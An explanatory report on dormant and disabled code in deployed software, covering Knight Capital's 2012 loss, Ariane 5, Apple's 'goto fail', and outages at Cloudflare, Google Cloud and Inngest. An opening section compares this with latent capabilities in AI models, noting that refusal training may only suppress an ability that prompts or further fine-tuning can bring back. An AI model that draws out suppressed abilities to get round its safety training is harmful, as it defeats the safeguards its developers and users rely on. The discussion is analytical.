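# Dormant code in deployed software and latent capabilities in AI models

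## Unused functions in programs and in trained models

Dormant code is code that remains in software and could still run, but that nobody uses. It builds up in most software that people maintain for years. For example, a company may replace a pricing rule but leave the old one in the program because deleting it takes effort and carries some risk. This is usually harmless, but occasionally the old code runs again after the software around it has changed since anyone last tested it. Some of the most expensive software failures on record began that way.

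A related problem arises with neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and sometimes try to remove certain knowledge from them entirely. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use, but that some prompt, setting or small amount of further training brings out. Latent capabilities seem similar to dormant code, but whether they really are depends on how each kind of system works. Conventional programs are easier to describe than neural networks.

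### From source code to a running service

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates this text into instructions a processor can execute. The result is called a build, and deployment means putting it on the machines that will run it. A large website may run on hundreds of servers, and engineers often update them in batches, so for a while some servers run the new build while others run the old one.

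Whether a function is still present can therefore depend on where one looks. It may be gone from the source code and still be running on a server that missed the last update, roughly as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012.

Many teams also separate the moment of deploying a function from the moment of turning it on. They do this with a feature flag, a stored value that the running program reads to decide whether to use a given piece of code:

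```
if flag("new_pricing"):
    total = new_price(basket)
else:
    total = old_price(basket)
charge(customer, total)
```

The value of `new_pricing` is stored outside the program, in a settings file or a database. While it is false, every customer pays the old price. When an engineer sets it to true, the program uses the new calculation from the next purchase on, without a new build or deployment. If the new prices turn out wrong, the engineer sets it back to false. A kill switch is a flag kept for that kind of emergency, to turn a function off quickly while the system is running.

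Suppose the new pricing works and the flag stays true for two years. The function `old_price` is now dormant. It is in the source and in the build on every server, and only the flag's stored value keeps it from running. If a programmer then deletes the flag check and the old branch, leaving only the call to `new_price`, but forgets to delete `old_price` itself, that function becomes unreachable, provided nothing else calls it. No setting can then make it run.

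The rest of this report uses the following definitions. *Unreachable code* cannot run in any execution of the program. *Dormant code* can still be called but is not in use. *Deactivated code*, a term from aviation, is code that engineers keep on purpose, with a documented way to prevent its use where they do not want it.

The first definition depends on what the program can do, regardless of what its programmers believe, and they can be wrong. An international standard on weaknesses in programming languages, ISO/IEC (2024), has a section on dead and deactivated code that also covers code that people believe is dead but that runs by accident. This can happen when a language allows several functions with the same name and picks the best match for each call. A developer may leave an old function in place, sure that nothing uses it, and the language's matching rules may then select it instead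 of the newer function the developer intended.

### Conflicting definitions of dead code

Fixed terms are necessary because the published standards contradict one another, above all on the word "dead".

MISRA C is a set of rules for writing safer programs in the language C, and it came out of the car industry. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* explains that, in MISRA C, unreachable code cannot be executed, while dead code can be executed but has no effect on what the program does. Separate rules forbid each. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, illustrates both with a short procedure that sets a result, runs a loop that may change it, and sets it again. A final test then overwrites the result and ends the procedure, whichever way the test comes out. Everything before the test is therefore dead, and the lines after it are unreachable. The rule against dead code is strict.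 In *Rule 2.2* (2016), a thread on MISRA's own forum, one contributor concluded that a superfluous type conversion in a single line counted as dead code, "even though common sense says that it doesn't".

CERT, a software security group at Carnegie Mellon University, departed from MISRA's usage in a recommendation, since merged into another, that defined dead code as code that is never executed. AdaCore notes that this is the traditional sense, and that the older name for MISRA's dead code is "useless code".

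*Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, a topic in NASA's software handbook, treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same thing. It groups together code that never runs, code whose result nothing uses, settings that nothing reads, and branches that cannot run "under current configuration". This is reasonable for the handbook's purpose, since the advice in each case is to find the code and remove it if possible. But a branch that cannot run under the current configuration may run under the next one, so a reader who wants to know which code might become active again needs to distinguish dormant code from dead code.

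A companion topic, NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, explains why such code is a concern. Space missions reuse software from earlier missions and inherit functions that they do not need. A mission has to verify only its own requirements, so its tests typically skip the inherited functions. If one of these functions runs in orbit, it may not have been tested for that spacecraft.

The most careful distinction between dead and deactivated code comes from civil aviation. Certification authorities accept DO-178 as a way for manufacturers to show that airborne software is fit for use. Its 1992 edition is DO-178B, and its 2011 edition is DO-178C. *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (Keaton, 2010) quotes the definitions in DO-178B. Under these definitions, dead code cannot be executed in any operational configuration of the target computer and is not traceable to a requirement. Deactivated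 code is present by design. It is either not intended to run at all, such as an unneeded part of an older component, or runs only in certain configurations, such as when a hardware pin or a software option enables it.

Johnson's *Software Development* reproduces a DO-178B requirement that the design description of a system with deactivated code explain how to ensure that nobody can enable that code in the target computer. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, this requirement was odd because the 1992 edition gave designers no guidance on meeting it and dealt with deactivated code mainly late in a project, at integration or when test coverage revealed gaps. DO-178C addresses deactivated code earlier, during planning and design. Developers must now identify the code early, trace it to requirements, build a mechanism to prevent accidental activation, and develop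 it like the rest of the code, with some relief for code that is not meant to run in any configuration. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the American regulator's own engineers, describes the new definition as correcting "numerous misconceptions" and has those engineers check that applicants use the term properly.

`old_price` could be deactivated code under these definitions, since a flag is a software option. An airliner would need a requirement for the function and a mechanism that stops anyone from flipping the flag by mistake. A web shop usually has neither, so its old function is merely dormant, even though the code may be identical.

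### A function with nothing left to do: Ariane 5

Some cases don't fit any of these categories well. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a function that served no purpose after liftoff.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement, with one active and the other on standby. Both ran the same software. Before launch, part of that software aligns the unit by calculating the directions of gravity and north, on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. The calculation is meaningless in flight, but it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off. The designers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, on earlier Ariane models,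 the launch team could resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The Board wrote that this was presumably because it seemed unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

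Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. One of the alignment function's internal values depended on that speed and grew too large to convert from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. Engineers had earlier found seven variables at risk of this error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to stay within a limit they had set on the processor's workload and partly because they reasoned that the values could not grow that large. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

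The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active one stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart. By the Board's timings, the alignment function would have ended about ten seconds later.

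The function was neither dormant nor unreachable, since it was running on schedule. It was also not "dead" in MISRA's sense. Although it was useless in every ordinary sense, removing it would have greatly changed the program's behaviour, because the two units would not have shut down. The aviation test of tracing code to a requirement might not have caught it either, because the function did have a requirement, though one that belonged to another rocket. A function can lose its purpose without anybody switching it off, so a search limited to disabled code would have missed this one.

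The Board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and added a general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". Deleting the function was not the obvious remedy, because the launcher still needed it on the ground.

### A check that could never run: "goto fail"

The other awkward case is the reverse, a function that everybody needed and that could not run. On 21 February 2014 Apple released an urgent update for the iPhone and iPad. The fault lay in the code for encrypted connections, the kind that a browser makes to a bank. When such a connection starts, the server may send a temporary key with a signature, which shows that the key comes from the holder of the site's certificate. Apple's software was supposed to check the signature. Reduced to its outline, with invented names, the code looked like this:

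```
if (earlier_step_failed)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
verify_signature();
fail:
    return err;
```

In C, an `if` without braces governs only the one statement after it, so the first `goto fail` runs only when something has gone wrong. The second looks as if it belongs to the same test, but it runs every time, and the program jumps past the signature check. The engineer Adam Langley explained the consequence the next day in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. At that point the variable `err` still holds the success value from the previous step, so the function reports a good signature whatever the server has sent. An attacker on the network could read or alter traffic that users believed was secure.

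The stray line had been in Apple's software since at least some versions of iOS 6, and ordinary precautions were poorly suited to finding it. Langley compiled a cut-down version of the code with two widely used compilers, Clang and GCC, and turned on "all" warnings in each, but got none about the unreachable line. Clang had a warning for this, but only as a separate option. A commenter on the CERT page recalled that GCC had dropped its own version because the results depended on the optimizer and changed from one release to the next. Testing was also hard, because it would have needed a server specially written to make mistakes deep inside the opening exchange. Langley put up a site that signed with the wrong key, and any device that loaded the page had the bug.

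The signature check was unreachable in the sense defined above. CERT's page calls it dead code, while MISRA C would call it unreachable. It is hard to classify under the aviation definitions. Although it could not run, it was not dead code, because it surely traced to a requirement, and it was not deactivated code, because nobody had disabled it on purpose.

A cleanup tool that deletes unreachable code would have deleted the signature check. Compilers usually leave such code out of the build too. The program would have behaved as before, but the clearest trace of the mistake would have been gone from the source. That may be why CERT advised finding out why a piece of code never runs before removing it. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6* described the repair as "restoring missing validation steps", although the steps had been in the source all along and the phones weren't running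 them.

### Weights in place of lines

A neural network also has source code, but not much of it, and reading it gives little idea of what the network can do. The code for a language model turns a piece of text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds these with stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. A large model has many billions of weights. No line in the program deals with French or chemistry. Much the same instructions run whether a user wants a sonnet or a tax calculation.

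Training sets the weights. They start out more or less random. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, and measures how far off the prediction was. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher value would have made the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

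Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error across an enormous quantity of text. The model learns to translate without anyone writing a translation function, because translating lowers its error on texts that contain translations.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers might use several thousand conversations in which an assistant politely refuses to answer a dangerous question. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as the original training and adjusts the same weights, unless the developers choose to hold some of them fixed.

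A toy model with two weights illustrates why no line or number belongs to one ability. Let the output be *w*₁ × *a* + *w*₂ × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the inputs. The model has two "abilities", which are to answer 5 to the input (1, 1) and 1 to the input (1, −1). The weights *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 2 produce both answers. Suppose someone wants to delete the first ability and keep the second. Setting *w*₁ to zero spoils both answers, which become 2 and −2, and setting *w*₂ to zero also spoils both. The weights *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = −0.5 give 0 for the first input and still give 1 for the second, but this solution changes both weights, and neither of them belonged to the first ability alone. Real networks are far larger and less uniform, and some parts of them do matter more to one task than to another, but those parts are not labelled, so nobody can remove an ability by finding its name in a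 file.

The software terms apply only partly to trained models. Developers do put ordinary programs around a model, such as a filter that blocks certain questions or a setting that withholds a tool, and an engineer can find and read these switches. Fine-tuning a model to refuse instead changes the model's weights, and it doesn't leave an old, unused branch beside a new one. In many models, nearly all the weights take part in every answer, including refusals. A user may get the same reply whether the training removed an ability or only suppressed it, so the reply doesn't show which happened.

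An engineer can look for `old_price` by searching the source, inspecting the build, and listing the servers that still run an older build. A model's abilities have no function names to search for. What would show that a function or an ability is gone after somebody has switched it off?

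## The Knight Capital loss of August 2012

In late July 2012, Knight Capital set out to delete Power Peg, a function unused for nine years, from the software that sent its orders to the stock market. Knight updated seven of the eight servers that ran the software, but no one noticed that the eighth still had the old version. On the morning of 1 August, that server began sending far more orders than Knight's customers had placed. About 45 minutes later, Knight held positions that would cost it more than $460 million.

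The best public account of the loss is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, warned in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) against reading the order as an explanation of the accident. The regulator's job was to establish which rules Knight had broken, and it reported little about what the people involved saw that morning or why their choices made sense to them. Even so, the order's sequence of events is more reliable than the popular retellings, several of which contain mistakes.

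### The router and its old function

Knight traded for itself and for customers, and in 2011 and 2012 it accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was an order router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's platform passed "parent" orders to SMARS, which sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available. A parent order to buy 300 shares might go out as three child orders for 100 shares each.

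While Knight used Power Peg, a separate function counted the shares traded for each parent order and signaled Power Peg to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the dormant code on its servers, where, in the SEC's words, it "remained present and callable", meaning that it could still be run.

The SEC did not explain what Power Peg was for. According to Nima Badizadegan's *The Knight Capital Disaster* (2023), it let a trader hold an order open at a fixed price, with SMARS renewing the order at that price each time it filled, until the trader cancelled it or the total reached some very large number. The account draws partly on Knight insiders and is, by its own description, second- or third-hand.

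Other retellings describe Power Peg as a test program that deliberately bought high and sold low. This idea probably comes from Nanex, a market data firm, which guessed that Knight had accidentally released its testing software into the live market. Durden republished the guess on the financial blog ZeroHedge in August 2012. The SEC's findings, published more than a year later, do not support it. Doug Seven's much-cited blog post *Knightmare* (2014) wrongly describes Power Peg as the share counter. Power Peg was the program that sent orders until the counter signaled it to stop.

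### The counter moves

In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps, so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. The SEC did not publish the code, but an invented outline shows how such a move could do the damage:

```
# before the move
filled = 0
while filled < parent.quantity:
    send_child_order()
    filled = shares_traded(parent)

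# after the move
filled = shares_traded(parent)
while filled < parent.quantity:
    send_child_order()
```

With a parent order for 300 shares, the earlier version recounts the traded shares after every child order and stops when the total reaches 300. The later version counts only once, before any trading, so it keeps comparing 0 with 300 and never stops. The counter itself still works correctly for any other program that calls it.

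Power Peg presumably worked when Knight retired it. Two years later, programmers rearranged one of its parts to suit other software that still used that part, and unintentionally made Power Peg dangerous. This can happen to any dormant function that shares parts with live code. The system around the function keeps changing, but the evidence that it works is only as recent as its last use or test.

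Knight may have had a warning. According to Badizadegan, Power Peg's automated tests began to fail during the 2005 work, and engineers deleted them because nobody used the function any more. That was understandable, since a failing test for a retired feature looks like clutter. The same account helps explain why Knight had kept the code. The firm had marked Power Peg as obsolete, moved its users to other options, and set the programs that sent orders to SMARS not to request it. The only step left was to remove it from SMARS itself, where its code was tangled up with functions that Knight still needed.

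### A reused flag and a missed server

The New York Stock Exchange planned a 1 August 2012 launch for its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, less than a month before the launch. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to handle the program's orders and intended it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Once Power Peg was removed, a "yes" in that flag would call the new code.

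The flag was sent with each order, unlike a feature flag stored in the program's settings. The SEC wrote of "orders sent with the repurposed flag", and Badizadegan describes the flag as a single bit in the message that carried each order. The message had no spare bits, so an engineer took one from a retired option. Because each order for the new program carried its own "yes", Knight had no single stored value that it could set back to "no". The flag's effect depended on the version of SMARS that received the order.

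Knight began installing the new version on 27 July, a few servers at a time. (Its quarterly filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), refers instead to an installation on 1 August.) A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

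Allspaw's list of unanswered questions included what had made the technician confident that every server was up to date. According to Badizadegan, a script copied the software to each server in turn. One server was down for maintenance and refused the connection, and the script skipped it without a warning and reported success. This is plausible, but Badizadegan also gives the number of SMARS servers as ten instead of eight, so the details should be treated with some caution. If the account is right, it weakens Seven's conclusion that automated deployment would have avoided the disaster, because Knight would already have had some automation, but nothing that compared the servers afterwards.

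### The morning of 1 August

From about 8:01 a.m., SMARS processed some of the new program's orders that customers had marked for early trading, and an internal Knight system began sending automated emails about them. It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", which might have reassured anyone who read it. These early orders were separate from the ones that caused the loss, as the SEC noted, but the same failed deployment caused the emails. They went to a group of Knight staff, who generally did not read them as they arrived because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

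When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which began sending child orders and had no working instruction to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, all small orders from retail investors. From these, SMARS sent millions of child orders and obtained more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. On average, each parent order led to about 19,000 executions of about 100 shares each, or nearly 1.9 million shares in total. Bloomberg News' early report, *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, cited anonymous sources who said the old system was multiplying trades by one thousand. The SEC's findings do not describe a fixed multiplier.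 The server kept sending orders, so the total depended on how long it ran.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold across 80 of the stocks. Across the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought, and it would have to buy those shares back. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent. In 37 of those, its trades made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by over 10 percent. Seven's account gives the "more than 50%" figure as if it applied to trading as a whole.

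Most of the trades stood. The exchange cancelled only those at prices at least 30 percent away from the opening level. These were in six of the 140 securities the exchange reviewed, according to Bloomberg News. Knight had to sell the remaining shares it had bought by accident, and Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that it lost $440 million doing so. Knight Capital (2012) later put the loss at $461.1 million before tax, including related costs, or about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes.

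Knight came close to bankruptcy but survived, although Seven and Badizadegan both write that the error bankrupted it. Its auditor wrote, in *Exhibit 99.1* to one of the company's filings, that the loss raised "substantial doubt" about whether Knight could stay in business. But on 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company, and Knight kept trading until it merged with a rival, Getco, in July 2013. That October it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their direct access to the markets.

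### The rollback

Exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted on Slashdot. Senior staff could also see large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account collected such trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool also lagged under heavy volume and gave inaccurate figures. The technology team had to look for the fault while SMARS was still trading.

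In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers returned to the previous version, which contained Power Peg. Orders with the flag set to "yes" were still arriving, so the seven servers began running Power Peg on them, as the eighth had been. The SEC did not say when this happened, so its findings do not show how much of the loss came before the rollback and how much after.

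Allspaw points out that returning to the last version that worked is a normal response to trouble after a release, though Knight's decision to do so looks like a blunder in hindsight. The new code was the obvious suspect because the trouble began on the day the new program opened, and the old version had run for years without a similar incident.

The old version had been safe in July because orders then did not carry the flag. A rollback restores an earlier version of the software, but other systems keep sending it current data. To make the old version safe again, Knight would also have had to hold back the new program's orders or stop SMARS altogether. Deleting a function from the current version does not remove it from earlier versions, which engineers usually keep for such emergencies.

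Accounts differ on whether Knight had a kill switch. Seven writes that there was none, while Badizadegan writes that staff used one at 10:15. The SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If a switch existed, staff still had to decide to use it while unsure which system was at fault.

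### Which safeguards would have prevented the loss

Several things had to go wrong for the accident to happen. Some of the safeguards that Knight lacked would have kept Power Peg from running at all, while others would have reduced the damage after it started. Allspaw objects to "could have" reasoning of this kind because it does not explain why people acted as they did. The objection is fair, but such reasoning can still show which step in the sequence each safeguard would have interrupted. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other events the same.

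| Safeguard | Effect on its own | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting Power Peg in 2003 | Prevents the loss | Knight chose to leave the code in place without safeguards against accidental activation |
| Retesting Power Peg in 2005 | Limits the loss if Knight repairs the counter; prevents it if Knight deletes the function | A retest could have revealed the disabled counter |
| Using a new flag in 2012 | Prevents the loss | Describes the reuse but does not list it as a violation |
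| Checking all eight servers | Prevents the loss | A simple double-check could have "averted the events of August 1" |
| Comparing outgoing with incoming orders | Limits the loss, probably to a small sum | Weak controls in SMARS made the other failings "more consequential" |
| An automatic capital limit | Limits the loss to an amount that depends on the threshold | Its absence hindered Knight in detecting the problem and reducing its effects |

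Either deleting the function or choosing a new flag would have worked for similar reasons. The eighth server would still have been out of date, and it might have rejected the new orders or treated them as ordinary ones, but a "yes" meant for the new code could not have started Power Peg. By Badizadegan's account, though, deletion meant untangling Power Peg from code in use, and a new flag would presumably have meant changing the format of the order messages.

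The value of a retest depends on what Knight would have done with the result. If Knight had repaired the counter, the eighth server would still have run the wrong function in 2012, but based on the SEC's description, it would have stopped sending orders once each parent order was filled. If Power Peg stopped only at some very large total, as Badizadegan says, the repair would have helped less. If the tests did fail in 2005 and engineers deleted them, the problem was more the belief that a failure in unused code did not matter than a lack of testing.

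J. R. Varma, in a blog post titled *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), called the missing retest the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious. This is a reasonable judgment of how badly Knight behaved. Copying files to only seven of eight machines is an ordinary slip, whereas changing part of a callable function without testing the whole leaves a hazard in place for years. But the slip was easier to catch in time. The first of the 97 emails was sent nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, and the SEC thought that a procedure for monitoring them could also have prevented the loss.

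Varma also disputed the finding that SMARS needed checks of its own. Varma argued that code that receives requests only from other code in the same system does not normally repeat its checks, just as a program does not ask for the customer's password again in every routine. This is a good argument against rechecking the orders SMARS received, but the SEC's example concerned the orders it sent out. The Knight systems that handled orders before SMARS could approve 212 valid orders but could not catch an error that arose inside SMARS, the last stage before the market. A running comparison of the shares sent out with the shares ordered would have exposed the fault within the first few orders, and if the comparison could block orders automatically, Knight would have lost very little money. Badizadegan reports that checks at this last stage became universal among trading firms after the accident.

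SMARS had one relevant control, a cap on how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the opening and meant them for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of orders.

A capital limit would have worked later than a comparison of orders, since it stops trading only after unwanted positions have built up. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades were collecting, but nothing stopped SMARS when the account exceeded it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, so whoever was watching had to know it already. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over the 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. At that pace, an automatic limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped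 the trading after about 40 seconds. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $7 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they reached their profit-and-loss limits.

Checking all eight servers would have been the easiest way to prevent what happened on 1 August, but a later rollback would still have been dangerous. The previous version of SMARS contained Power Peg, and the new orders would still have carried Power Peg's old flag. If Knight had rolled back because of an unrelated bug, all eight servers would have started Power Peg. A commenter on Seven's post suggested using two releases. The first would delete Power Peg, and the second would add the new function only after the first had been installed and verified on every server. Rolling back the second release would then have returned the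 servers to a version without Power Peg.

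## Other ways in which disabled functions come back

Power Peg started because orders arrived with its old flag set to "yes". Old code can also start when a flag has no value.

### Settings that nobody could fetch

A program that reads feature flags needs an answer even when it cannot reach the place that stores them. Programmers therefore write a default into the code:

```
if flag("use_new_path", default=False):
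    send_by_new_path(request)
else:
    send_by_old_path(request)
```

A feature flag's default value takes effect only when the program cannot fetch the stored value. Engineers can therefore set the stored value to true for every customer, leave the default at false, and notice nothing wrong for years. If a copy of the program then starts while the flag store is unreachable, it uses the default and handles requests with the old code.

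*Root Cause Analysis* (Scheufler, Muzammil A. and Lambright, 2026) describes an incident of this kind at Inngest, a company that schedules and runs functions for its customers' software. Inngest used gRPC, a fast system for calls between programs, for some of its internal traffic. It had kept an older path over the web protocol HTTP so it could move individual customers back if gRPC caused trouble. On 10 July 2026, Inngest's services lost contact with the outside company that supplied their flag values. Inngest also deployed a release that day, and the newly started copies of its services fell back to their default values, which sent part of the internal traffic over the old path.

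The old path seems to have worked as designed, but it overloaded the network. Lookups of other machines' addresses rose about tenfold, new connections took much longer to set up, and traffic on one important internal route almost stopped. Customers' functions ran late or failed from 16:45 to 17:45 UTC. Power Peg had broken since its last use, and a simple test would have exposed the fault. But a few test requests on Inngest's old path would probably have succeeded, because the trouble appeared only when a lot of traffic moved there at once.

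Another default started a migration that sent scheduling work to the wrong place. Scheduling was disrupted for 125 minutes, but the flags caused only part of the disruption. The same release had an unrelated bug that made some events fail from 16:10, nine minutes before the first flag errors. Inngest rolled the release back at 17:40, and the network recovered within seven minutes. The flag supplier was restoring its service at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the rollback helped.

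LaunchDarkly, a company that sells feature flags, describes the usual order of fallbacks in its notice *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026). A program uses the last known value if it has a local copy, and otherwise the value written in its code. LaunchDarkly's outage was also on 10 July, but Inngest did not name its supplier, and neither company has connected the two incidents.

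Inngest has since given some critical flags static values, so those settings no longer depend on the supplier. Deleting the old path would also have protected the network, but Inngest would have had no alternative to offer if gRPC failed for a customer. A less drastic precaution is to change the default to the new path once most traffic uses it.

### The kill switch that failed at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, the company caused an outage by turning off a tool it did not need, and it published an explanation the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

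Cloudflare engineers were responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To catch attacks that exploited it, they let the company's firewall hold up to 1 megabyte of each request in memory for inspection, up from 128 kilobytes. They introduced this change gradually and noticed along the way that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off, using a different system that updated every server within seconds.

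Each firewall rule consists of a filter, which selects some traffic, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and the testing tool used it to test new rules on live traffic. The engineers used a kill switch to disable those rules. They followed the written procedure, and the switch had worked several times before, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule.

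The switch correctly skipped the rule. The program then tried to collect the results. Slightly simplified and with some names changed, the lines that failed were:

```
if outcome.action == "execute" then
  outcome.execute.results = all_results[outcome.execute.position]
end
```

The second line needs an object called `outcome.execute`, which the program creates when it carries out an "execute" rule. The program had skipped this rule, so the object did not exist. But the rule's action was still "execute", so the check on the first line passed. Lua, the programming language, raised an error, and the server sent the visitor an error page. Checking that the object existed before using it would have prevented the error.

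The failure affected websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy software and a standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and ended when engineers reversed the change. Cloudflare wrote that the error had existed undetected for many years. The newer proxy, written in the stricter language Rust, did not have it.

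In this case the disabled function stayed off, and live code failed in a situation that had never come up before. A search for unused code would probably have missed the faulty line, because it ran without trouble whenever the test rules were on. Engineers usually test a function by turning it on, but somebody also has to test the program with the function turned off, because that is a distinct version of the program.

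Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can cause unforeseen failures. That is true in general, but this failure would have been easy to find. Cloudflare's post names four typical actions, and testing the switch on one rule of each type would have exposed the error.

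By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that releases settings changes gradually, watches for errors and automatically reverses bad changes. It can handle control flags like the one in the December outage. But a gradual release slows down a kill switch, which is meant to act fast. That would have been fine for a harmless testing tool, but if a firewall rule is blocking legitimate visitors, every minute of delay prolongs the damage. Cloudflare says that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, so some may still go out all at once.

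### New code at Google Cloud

Google Cloud had a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025 after data reached code that had never run in production. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of check to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's limits. Google released the new version region by region to catch faults before they spread. However, the faulty part of the code could run only after a certain kind of change to the stored policies. Nobody made such a change during the release, so the faulty code reached every region without running.

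At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds. The new code crashed when it tried to use the missing values, because its programmers had not written it to handle blank fields. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new code included a "red button", a kill switch that made Service Control bypass the check, and the engineers had applied it everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. Most regions recovered within two hours. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they were reading from. Google (2025) put the whole outage at three hours. It listed more than 70 Google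 Cloud products as affected, along with Gmail, Google Meet and eight other office products.

ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, called the code "dormant". This fits the definition used here, although the code was new rather than retired like Power Peg. It had never been able to handle blank fields. The release went smoothly but didn't exercise the faulty code, so Google had no evidence from live use that it worked.

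Deleting the new check was not a sensible remedy, because Google wanted it. In its report, Google blamed missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, and claimed that with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging", a trial environment used before release. It might not have been. A flag would have let Google turn the check on for its own projects first, but the crash also required a policy with blank fields, and the trial might not have included one. A flag would more reliably have limited the damage, because Google could have turned the check on one region at a time, and the bad policy would have crashed Service Control only in regions where the check was already on.

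Google promised to put all changes to its critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It also promised to gradually distribute the kind of data that had activated the code, which addresses the cause more directly. Google had released the code carefully over two weeks, but then sent the data everywhere in seconds. Cloudflare similarly released software gradually but changed settings instantly. The additional flags will create work, since each one can leave behind an old branch that somebody must eventually delete.

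### Hidden scenes on a game disc

Players of the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* searched for disabled code and turned it on, whereas in the earlier cases nobody intended the code to run as it did.

Rockstar Games released *San Andreas* for the PlayStation 2 in October 2004 and for the PC and Xbox in June 2005. The discs contained an unfinished mini-game in which the player controlled the main character during simulated sex. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, later brought a case against Rockstar and its parent company, Take-Two. The FTC's *Complaint* (2006) described the mini-game as "edited out of game play" but still present in the game's code.

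On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version came out, the Dutch programmer Patrick Wildenborg posted a modification called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the mini-game. He explained that it cleared a "censor flag" in the game, according to an article by Haines for the technology news site The Register. While the flag was set, players who visited a girlfriend's house for coffee saw only the outside of the house; clearing it made the explicit scenes part of normal play. An update two days later undressed the female characters, using nude images that had also been left unused on the disc. Within weeks, console players could reach the same scenes with extra hardware or software.

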